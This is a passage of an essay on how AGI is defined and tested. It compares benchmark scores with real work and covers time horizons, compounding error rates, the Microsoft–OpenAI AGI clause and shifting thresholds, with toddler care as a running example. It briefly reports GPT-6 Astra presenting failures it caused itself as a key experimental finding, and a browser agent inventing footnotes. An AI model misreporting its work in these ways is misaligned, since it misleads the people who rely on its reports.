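In both benchmarks, someone has already decided what needs doing. The AI gets one set of instructions and the necessary files, and submits its work without asking questions or showing anyone a draft. Brand and Burnham expect models with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but mostly for isolated tasks that a person delegates and then checks. They describe a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, that is somewhat closer to office work. The relevant documents for a banking, consulting or legal task are mixed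 in with duplicates and files from unrelated projects. These tasks take experts only about two hours, but the best model in February 2026 completed 30 per cent of them.

Looking after a toddler for an afternoon would fail nearly every condition for inclusion. The carer has to be there in person and interact with the child the whole time, and nobody can write the instructions in advance. Some of the results of good care don't show for years.

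Some benchmark designers leave work out for commercial reasons. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think GDPval was wrong to choose its fields by their share of GDP. They want to know where the most advanced models will have the largest effects, so their own benchmark covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. They point out that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Their approach is sensible for tracking what the most advanced models can do, but it measures generality poorly because it deliberately excludes ordinary work.

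The business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) uses a similarly restricted definition in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He takes AGI to mean being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He acknowledges that this definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

### Epoch's attempts to automate its own staff

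*How close is AI to taking my job?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, argues that benchmarks lead researchers to measure what is easy to test rather than what they want to know. It attributes this to the need to run tests quickly and often, which restricts them to "clean" tasks with a definite end. Its main example is GDPval, a benchmark on which models matched experts soon after it appeared, though the effects on the economy remained small.

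That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because small economic effects could mean either that GDPval overstates what models can do or that firms have been slow to use them. Telling these apart requires giving a model real work and checking the results, as Epoch researcher Anson Ho did with three of his own tasks.

He asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 settings. The site worked, but it made wrong predictions and lacked some features. He then had Claude Opus 4.5 write an article from data he supplied, and after two rounds of feedback and about 40 comments, he still thought it would be easier to start again. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which he finds boring and takes him about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to one of them but made up the footnotes. At one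 point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than 10,000 subscribers.

Ho gave each task a 5 or 10 per cent chance of being within reach of AI by the end of 2026, and expected that chance to reach 50 per cent between late 2027 and early 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job even once AI could do these tasks. For example, if an AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, they would spend their time on follow-up questions during the recording, which would become the new bottleneck.

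Epoch later turned the exercise into a benchmark of 11 tasks, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

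Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with six models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but none of the six models met the standard for an employee.

This is the most direct evidence that high benchmark scores don't yet amount to the ability to do a job. But it comes from one small organisation whose staff write about AI for a living, and they both set the standard and judged the work. Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and now partly automates that work. A benchmark that drops tasks once models can do them will keep recording failures even as models do more of the organisation's work. The 65 per cent therefore covers only tasks that were still difficult, and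 a model may be able to do a larger share of Epoch's routine work.

Some people who tried the same models on software were more positive. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra, used it heavily on practical tasks, and concluded that it belonged to a new class of fully capable AI engineers. Benchmark scores probably match usefulness more closely in programming than in other kinds of work, because programmers can often run a program to see whether it works.

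### How long a task a model can finish

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by "time horizons". It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how often a model completes each one. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. The model may finish much sooner than the person.

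Huxiu gives GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success and 70 minutes at 80 per cent. In February, Epoch AI expected models to reach about a day at 50 per cent by the end of the year. It said horizons were doubling roughly twice a year, but were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that required looking at a screen and clicking. A five-hour horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes for such work. This makes Ho's experience with the footnotes seem less surprising.

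If Astra were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80 per cent horizon of almost four hours. Its actual 80 per cent horizon is less than a third of that, so it must fail some fairly short tasks while completing some very long ones.

METR's curve also allows a rough guess at higher standards. With $t$ as the time a person needs and $h$ as the 50 per cent horizon, the curve has the form

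$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Astra's two figures give $\beta \approx 0.6$. On the same curve, its horizon would be about 18 minutes at a 90 per cent success rate and about 19 seconds at 99 per cent. The last figure is not reliable as a literal estimate, because it lies far from the data and a few badly written tasks could produce it. But it shows how little assurance someone who needs near-certainty can take from a 12-hour horizon.

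Time horizons may not apply to other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety compared the models' success on the freelance projects with the hours freelancers had spent on them, and found that the models did no worse on the longer projects. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

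Childcare fits the idea of a time horizon even less well. A babysitter's shift lasts four hours because the parents are out that long, and the second hour is no harder than the first. A model's 12-hour horizon for programming doesn't show that it can look after a toddler for ten minutes.

### One hundred steps at 99 per cent

Long responsibilities are difficult partly because small risks add up. If a system succeeds at each step with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through $n$ steps without a failure is

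$$P(\text{no failure}) = p^{\,n}$$

A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, so it will make at least one mistake on nearly two out of three such jobs.

Suppose that someone looking after a child for ten hours has to make one judgement a minute, such as whether the child can reach the kettle or whether the silence in the next room is normal.

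| Success at each step | 100 steps without a failure | 600 steps without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 94% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Human carers would also do badly on the last column. They look at their phones and forget things, but the children are nearly always fine, because most lapses are harmless and a carer usually notices the others in time. Suppose a machine that is 99 per cent reliable makes six mistakes a day. If it corrects nine in ten of them, and one in a thousand of the rest injures the child, there will be an injury about once every 1,700 days. The chance of at least one injury in a year of 250 days is then about 14 per cent, which is far better than the table suggests but still much too high.

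How often the machine detects and corrects its mistakes matters most. If it corrected 99 per cent of them instead of 90 per cent, the yearly risk would fall to about 1.5 per cent, even if it made just as many. Benchmarks that mark only the finished work reward this ability indirectly. Astra's pilot experiment is worrying because Astra had access to the failed runs but mistook them for a discovery.

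Assuming that mistakes are independent can make the risk look higher or lower than it is. If all the mistakes happened on one day in a hundred, the other 99 days would be free of them. But machines of the same model share weaknesses, so a robot that misjudges a particular kind of stair gate could endanger every family that owns that model, whereas a human babysitter with the same weakness endangers one family.

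### Theorems, shops and call centres

AI models have hardly any room left to improve on mathematics tests. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems, was about 5 per cent when that tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

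Running a shop needs only simple arithmetic, but an early attempt to have a model do it went badly. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, while people did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. The shop lost money, though later models made large profits in simulated vending businesses.

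A newer test comes closer to an ordinary office job. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on 18 models that worked through simulated nine-hour days, following an organisation's rules as their responsibilities changed. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days, Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, and 13 models less than 20 per cent. If success on one day didn't affect success on another, even Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week only about 16 per cent of the time.

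FrontierMath, the shop and the simulated office all measure capability, which employment figures do not. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) finds that the number of people working in call centres worldwide is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the Philippines, however, the industry association says contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *The Straits Times*.

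These figures reflect adoption and everything else that affects how many people call centres hire. A model might be able to handle half of all calls while employment fell by only 5 per cent, because contracts have years to run or customers insist on speaking to a person. Employment could also fall by 5 per cent without any use of AI, if companies made their phone numbers harder to find.

Even widespread adoption of AI can leave employment almost unchanged. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises a survey in which 78 per cent of firms said they used AI, but executives reported almost no net effect on employment over three years. They estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. A firm counts as a user whether it has automated a department or bought a few subscriptions, so the 78 per cent figure is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

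FrontierMath's 98 per cent is better compared with the results from the shop and Epoch's office tasks, where AI was actually given the work, than with the call centres' 5.3 per cent. The gap between FrontierMath and the call centres should therefore not be interpreted as a failure of intelligence.

### Why a team of copies may not be a firm

In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Google DeepMind economists Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) offer another explanation for why impressive scores have changed the economy so little. They argue that economic change depends on thresholds of coordination as well as individual skill. Benchmarks usually test one AI system working alone, but most goods and services come from organisations in which people with different strengths work together.

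*0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes an experiment that tested 100 people in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. A person's score in one field hardly predicted their score in another, and pairs chosen for their complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs.

An invented example shows why this could put machines at a disadvantage. Anna scores 9 out of 10 in mathematics and 3 in writing, while Ben scores 3 and 9. An AI scores 7 in both, so its total is 14 and theirs are 12 each. But if Anna does the mathematics and Ben does the writing, together they score 9 in both. Adding a second copy of the AI doubles the amount of work done, but the two copies together still score 7 in both.

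The weak correlation between fields is surprising, because human abilities correlate reliably in other studies. A sample of a hundred volunteers with similar abilities could produce such a result by chance. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people differ from each other more than copies of one model do, which is clearly true.

Imas distinguishes two thresholds that AI must pass to count as superintelligent. It becomes "supercompetent" through gains in individual skills such as coding, and "supercooperative" through gains in the ability of agents to work together. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms stop growing when it costs more to organise another piece of work inside the firm than to buy it from outside. 新智元 reports that in the DeepMind team's model, the best size for a firm made up only of AI agents is about seven copies. If agents became much better at coordinating,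 that limit could disappear and one enormous AI firm might take over a market.

In the model, wages change before employment does. Once AI matches the average person, experts' pay falls even if no firm dismisses anyone. When AI surpasses every expert at individual skills, top programmers earn a fraction of what they did at their peak, and the best-paid people are coordinators, who had the lowest scores on the individual tests. Employment figures could therefore look healthy for some time after machines had become highly capable, and experts' pay would give labour economists an earlier warning.

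These results come from an economic model and depend on its assumptions about how firms compete. Coordination also can't explain all the findings in this section, because Epoch's tasks were mostly ones that a single employee does alone, and the AI models still didn't do them well enough. A babysitter also works alone for most of an afternoon, though she has to coordinate with the parents and the child.

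新智元 quotes Sol Messing of DeepMind, who thinks people should ask whether an AI can run a law firm rather than whether it can pass the bar exam. Whether an AI can run a law firm is a good question about the economy, but it seems too high a standard for general intelligence, because most lawyers can't run one.

### What the gap shows about intelligence

A capable graduate would also fail at many jobs on her first morning if nobody told her how the office worked or let her ask questions, because she would lack information. To learn about a machine's intelligence from its failure at work, testers have to know how a competent newcomer would do with the same instructions, tools and time. Epoch compared the models with its own staff, who have spent years learning what an Epoch chart should look like, so a cluttered chart from Fable 5.1 is only weak evidence of poor judgement. Astra's misreading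 of its own experiment is better evidence, because an intelligent person who had never heard of Epoch could have noticed that a bad setting had caused the missing answers.

Failure after teaching is more informative than failure at the first attempt. Nilsson wanted machines that could learn a job as people do, and Ho's 40 comments on the article were a small test of this. Opus 4.5 fixed some of the problems and introduced others. A new colleague who did the same every week would worry her manager much more than one who wrote a bad first draft. That model is now a year old, and its successors may respond better to criticism, but few benchmarks would show this because hardly any ask a model to revise its work after feedback.

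The test scores reflect real ability despite the gap. Models that saturated FrontierMath have also helped to settle problems that nobody had solved, which memorised answers can't explain. But this ability is a much weaker sign of other abilities in a model than it would be in a person.

If Fable 5.2's successors complete every project in the Remote Labor Index, they will have shown that they can do a great deal of valuable work for clients who know what they want, but not that they can look after a two-year-old.

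## Why thresholds are revised once machines meet them

If a model completed every project in the Remote Labor Index, some people would say freelance work had never been a good test of general intelligence, and the model's developers would accuse them of changing the standard after it had been met. Similar arguments have followed several of AI's best-known successes. The critics had sometimes learned something about the test, but in other cases they had only changed their minds about what they wanted from it.

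### Chess and the Turing test

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might even get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost to IBM's Deep Blue, which could not hold a conversation. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* observes that chess, which people had used as a proxy for thinking, suddenly mattered less. The article cites Hofstadter's view that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets their definition, and dismiss the skill as mechanical so that humans remain special.

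Pride may partly explain why people stopped using chess as a test of intelligence, but they also had a good reason. They had expected a champion chess program to have many other abilities, and Deep Blue had none of them.

In the standard form of Alan Turing's 1950 test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used an easier version in which the interrogator talks to only one of them. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and real people to be human 67 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the standard version with 126 students and 158 online workers, in games of up to five minutes. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human,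 where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| System | Told to play a character | Not told to play one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | | 23% |
| GPT-4o | | 21% |

The instructions told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used some slang, mostly answered in fewer than five words and didn't know much about the world. They doubled its score without changing its underlying abilities, so the test can't measure only general ability. Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't fully explain the result either, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

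In Jones and Bergen's Turing test study, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness directly and intelligence at most indirectly.

GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test barely made the news, according to Scientific American. Philosophers had argued as early as 1964 that human judges are too easily fooled, and Nilsson proposed his employment test 20 years before GPT-4.5 passed, so it would be unfair to attribute the muted reaction entirely to moving goalposts. A friend of the article's author thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. They probably would have on first meeting it, but they might have changed their minds after working with it for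 a month, as many people have since.

### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI kept revising their threshold for AGI although nobody had declared that a machine had met it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the changes through public statements and press reports.

| Date | How the companies would know that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
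|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The announcement didn't say | Microsoft would license "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023, reported in December 2024 | OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its early investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an independent panel would verify it | Payments to Microsoft, its exclusive rights, and its access to confidential research methods |
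| April 2026 | They no longer needed to know | Nothing |

OpenAI's charter defined AGI but gave no procedure for checking whether a system met the definition. The $100 billion condition was much more precise but had little to do with intelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) points out that if ordinary product income counted, the condition could be only a time limit.

Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced that October, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if the panel verified AGI, so a declaration of AGI already mattered less. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. The announcement by OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention AGI, but it says OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison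 and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer from this phrase that the clause is gone.

Fletcher and Vu Khan suggest that such a clause may reward delay, ambiguity or a shifting definition. That seems right for Microsoft, which stood to lose rights and income once AGI arrived. OpenAI mostly had the opposite financial interest, since a verified declaration would have ended its payments to Microsoft. But OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power, which gave it reasons to avoid a dispute.

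### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause disappeared. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He told them he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

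Journalists differed over how much Brockman had claimed. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, presents his claim as a plain announcement, while Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, stresses that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI. When a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes this answer in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

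In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had first expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would agree on, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". This is a fair description, but OpenAI's charter still defines AGI by economically valuable work, and Astra completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. On that evidence, Astra doesn't meet the charter's definition.

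TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* describes it as odd that the launch materials left out GDPval, the benchmark OpenAI built to measure such work. OpenAI may have left it out because other companies' models already did so well on its public tasks that another high score would have shown little. Still, readers had no GDPval score with which to check the claim against OpenAI's charter.

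Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that announcing an era is a historical claim, which is harder to prove wrong than a claim that a system has passed a test. He compares Astra to the first smartphone, which began the smartphone era without most of the features phones have now. But people could only recognise that beginning because they knew what came afterwards, and on the day Astra launched, nobody knew what would follow it.

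People lower thresholds as well as raise them. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, claimed that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, as it then stood, might have deprived Microsoft of its rights to the model.

### Telling the causes apart

People may revise a threshold because machines can pass the test without the wider ability it was supposed to indicate. Deep Blue, for example, won at chess but couldn't do the other things that chess skill was supposed to indicate. Testers can also check for this problem by changing something unrelated to general ability and seeing whether the result changes, as it did when GPT-4.5 was given a character to play in a Turing test.

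Developers may instead have trained their systems towards the test, in which case the systems should do worse on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Scores did drop on Mercor's extended version of GDPval, but the new tasks may have been harder. Testing models trained before the original tasks were published could separate the two explanations. If these models do equally well on both sets, the new tasks aren't harder, and training towards the test is the likely cause of the newer models' drop.

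The distinction matters because new questions can fix a benchmark that developers have trained towards, but no number of new positions would have made chess a good test of general intelligence.

Sometimes the concept was never precise, so people who agree about everything a system can do still disagree about whether it counts. Aguilera Briones cites a research team that claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics mostly accepted the team's account of what the model did, but disputed whether it amounted to general intelligence. Aguilera Briones also considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological test batteries, levels of capability or efficient learning. Someone could therefore reverse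 the verdict by switching definitions, perhaps without noticing. A survey 20 years ago collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence.

Finally, people may revise a threshold because they gain from doing so. The best evidence would be someone changing their verdict on the same system when their incentives changed. If Brockman had said in March 2026 that OpenAI's current model was not AGI, and in May that the same model was, the end of the clause would be the obvious explanation. His actual announcement can't show this because it came with a new and much stronger model.

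Hofstadter's explanation implies that everyone gains from revising the threshold, because people like to think that humans are special. An experiment could test whether this pride explains the revisions. Researchers would tell one group of people that a machine built only for a certain task can do it, and another group that a machine with many other abilities can do it. They would then ask both groups how much intelligence the task requires. The first group has a good reason to lower its estimate. If the second group lowers its estimate just as much, pride becomes a more likely explanation.

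### When a pass should make people doubt the test

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is generally intelligent, and that 90 per cent of general systems would pass a certain test. With $q$ as the share of narrow systems that would also pass, the probability that a system is general once it has passed is

$$P(\text{general} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + q \times 0.9}$$

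| Narrow systems that pass ($q$) | Probability that a system that passed is general |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

Before 1997, someone might reasonably have put $q$ at about 1 per cent for beating the world chess champion. After looking at how Deep Blue worked, they should have put it at 50 per cent or more. Revising the threshold was rational because they had learned that the test was weaker than they thought. It did not require them to change their idea of general intelligence.

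A pass can justify doubts about a test even before anyone has looked inside the machine. Suppose people think $q$ is equally likely to be 1 or 50 per cent. If it is 1 per cent, about 10 per cent of all systems will pass. If it is 50 per cent, about 54 per cent of them will. A pass therefore makes it about 85 per cent likely that the test is the easy kind, with $q$ at 50 per cent, and only about 28 per cent likely that the system is general.

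This reasoning doesn't justify dismissing every test in turn. If a single system passes ten tests, each of which half of narrow systems would pass, the probability that it is general rises to about 98 per cent. The calculation assumes that a shortcut for one test is no help with the others. Dismissing results one by one is much harder to justify for current language models, which have done well on many different tests, than for Deep Blue, which had only one success.

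A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. On the same assumptions, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is general by 1.8, while a failure divides them by five. A system with ten passes and three failures has only about a 24 per cent chance of being general. Some of the arguments about present models could arise because one person is thinking of the passes and another of the failures.

### What AGI meant in 2010

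Around the end of 2025, a poster on the forum LessWrong argued that people in 2010 would have recognised the AI agents of the time as AGI, and that people had changed the definition once such agents existed.

Someone who had searched the early sources replied that there had been no agreed definition to change. Goertzel and Pennachin admitted in their book that general intelligence wasn't a fully well-defined term. Other sources referred vaguely to general problem-solving, or cited a mathematical theory of intelligence that didn't supply a practical test. The clearest old definition was Nilsson's, which required a machine to be able to learn any job a human can do. Language models hadn't met it.

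The original poster answered that AGI had meant generality to them. The system should be able to play chess, talk about chess, get bored with it and change the subject. Hofstadter had imagined something very close to this in 1979. Another participant, a software developer, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about half of his job and none of the rest. A third participant thought it fair to revise the old definitions because they rested on the mistaken assumption that different abilities would arrive together.

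The poster has a reasonable case if the old meaning was the vague one. Goertzel and Pennachin also wrote of systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve ones unknown when the systems were created. Astra arguably fits that description, since it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, but people can disagree about whether its degree of self-understanding is "reasonable".

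The reply is correct about the clear definition, and it was still correct a year later. In November 2026, none of the models that Epoch tested met its standard for an employee, and no robot could learn to look after a toddler. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a model stores what it learns in its parameters or in written notes. Nilsson could have accepted that, since an employer doesn't care how a worker remembers the procedure as long as the worker learns the job. Anyone who has used Nilsson's definition since 2010 hasn't changed their standard for artificial general intelligence.

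### Definitions with version numbers

One remedy is to give each definition of AGI a date and a version number, as engineers do with technical standards. A system could then meet the 2025 version and fail the 2028 version. When a definition changed, its maintainers would publish the reason and apply the new version to older systems too, but keep the earlier results on record.

The definition would also need rules about who may change it. Aguilera Briones asks who writes, certifies and revises a definition, and OpenAI's charter does badly on these questions. The charter's wording hasn't changed since at least March 2019, but it names nobody to certify a system, and Brockman still treated AGI as something much looser.

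The contract with Microsoft eventually included an independent panel, but the two companies could agree to abolish the whole arrangement. They also never published the contractual definition, so outsiders could not check their February 2026 statement that it was unchanged.

Version numbers show that a threshold has been revised, but not whether the revision is justified. They could also make things worse if there were dozens of versions and every company cited the one its product met.

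### Ng's test with undisclosed tasks

In his New Year letter *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a "Turing-AGI Test". A judge designs several days of remote work and gives it to either an AI or a skilled professional. Both have a computer with internet access and software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge might train them as call centre operators, then give them feedback while they take calls. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

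Neither the AI nor the person knows the task beforehand. Ng argues that when developers know a benchmark's questions, they end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. The training period is as valuable as keeping the task secret, because it tests whether the machine can learn a job, which is what Nilsson wanted.

Letting the judge choose the task helps only if the judge chooses well. Turing's interrogators could also ask whatever they liked, and in Jones and Bergen's study most of them made small talk. Ng recalls that in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's test, simulating typing errors may have done more to fool the judges than intelligence did. A judge who wanted an AI to fail could pick a task that suited it badly, and Ng writes that it would be good if every system fell short, because this would reduce the hype about AGI. Drawing tasks at random from a sealed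 list, and hiding from the markers which worker was the AI, would prevent most of these problems.

A single task would still be a small sample of human work, and an "Economic Turing Test" that Fletcher and Vu Khan attribute to Ben Mann of Anthropic covers far more. An AI passes for a particular job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and "transformative AI" arrives once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This defines the threshold by share of work, and also tests whether employers want the worker. Both proposals would leave out looking after a toddler, Ng's because all the work happens through a computer, and Mann's in practice because parents would notice that the babysitter was a robot.

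### Predictions made in advance

Researchers can also commit to a threshold before they see the results. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, including the claim that interrogators would do no better than chance at telling the persona-prompted models from people, so they couldn't redefine a pass after seeing that interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time.

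But registering what counts as a pass doesn't settle what a pass would mean. Hofstadter's 1979 prediction is more useful here, even though it was wrong, because he said what else a champion chess program would be able to do. When Deep Blue couldn't do those things, it was clear that champion-level chess didn't require them. A good registered prediction about AGI would name a test, estimate how many narrow systems could pass it, and list other tasks that a passing system should be able to do.

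People who set higher standards should also record when they set them. Bauschard mentions a thought experiment by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it discovers general relativity. Hardly any human could do this, so it is too strict a test of human-level generality. But if someone proposed the test before models could do ordinary research, they can't fairly be accused of inventing it to exclude the latest model.

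### Objections to a robot nanny

If a company's robot looked after hundreds of two-year-olds, each for an afternoon, in unfamiliar homes and without human help, this would be strong evidence of general intelligence but not proof. The trial would also be too short to show that the robot almost never causes serious harm.

Many people would object to calling a machine AGI even if it passed a childcare trial. It is fair to raise an objection afterwards if it depends on something the trial revealed, but objections based on what everyone already knew should be stated before the trial.

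| Objection | Fair afterwards, or to state now? |
|---|---|
| A person was secretly controlling the robot | Fair afterwards, because the robot didn't meet the conditions |
| The company had practised in copies of the trial homes | Fair afterwards, for the same reason |
| The robot put every child in front of a screen for four hours | Fair afterwards if nobody had thought to forbid it |
| It can't cope with a four-year-old | Fair afterwards as evidence of narrowness, but stronger if someone predicted it |
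| It needed far more practice than any babysitter | State now, with a limit on how much is acceptable |
| It doesn't love the child | State now |
| It can't do mathematics | State now |
| Childcare doesn't need much intelligence | State now |

The screen is the most interesting case because it would show the test had a shortcut. Testers could reasonably forbid it in the next trial and treat the first pass as weaker evidence, but they would be wrong to keep raising new objections of this kind after every trial without ever saying what would satisfy them.

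Children may well need carers who love them. But requiring love means requiring good care, and possibly consciousness, and nobody has claimed that an afternoon's trial would detect love. Anyone who considers love part of general intelligence will not be satisfied by any behavioural test, and should say so before a company spends years trying to pass one.

People who say childcare doesn't need much intelligence are making a claim about $q$ that others can test in advance. A foundation could offer a prize for the *narrowest* machine that gets through a realistic simulation of an afternoon with a toddler. If several simple machines succeeded, a later pass by a sophisticated robot would be little evidence of general intelligence, because childcare, like chess, would have turned out not to require it. If years of attempts failed, the claim would look much weaker. A simulation would avoid putting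 children at risk, though it would miss some of the difficulties of handling a real child.

If testers state their objections in advance, developers can train for them. Testers can limit this by publishing the kinds of task they care about but keeping the specific tasks secret. For example, they might announce that any robot that passes will then be given three related jobs, without revealing that the jobs are helping at a six-year-old's birthday party, spending an afternoon with a confused old man and running a school lost-property office.

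Robot makers should accept the same rule. A company can say now that its robot needs a tidy house and a year of practice, and point to those conditions if the robot fails. But if the company advertises the robot as generally intelligent and it then loses track of a toddler, it is too late to argue that childcare was never a test of intelligence.
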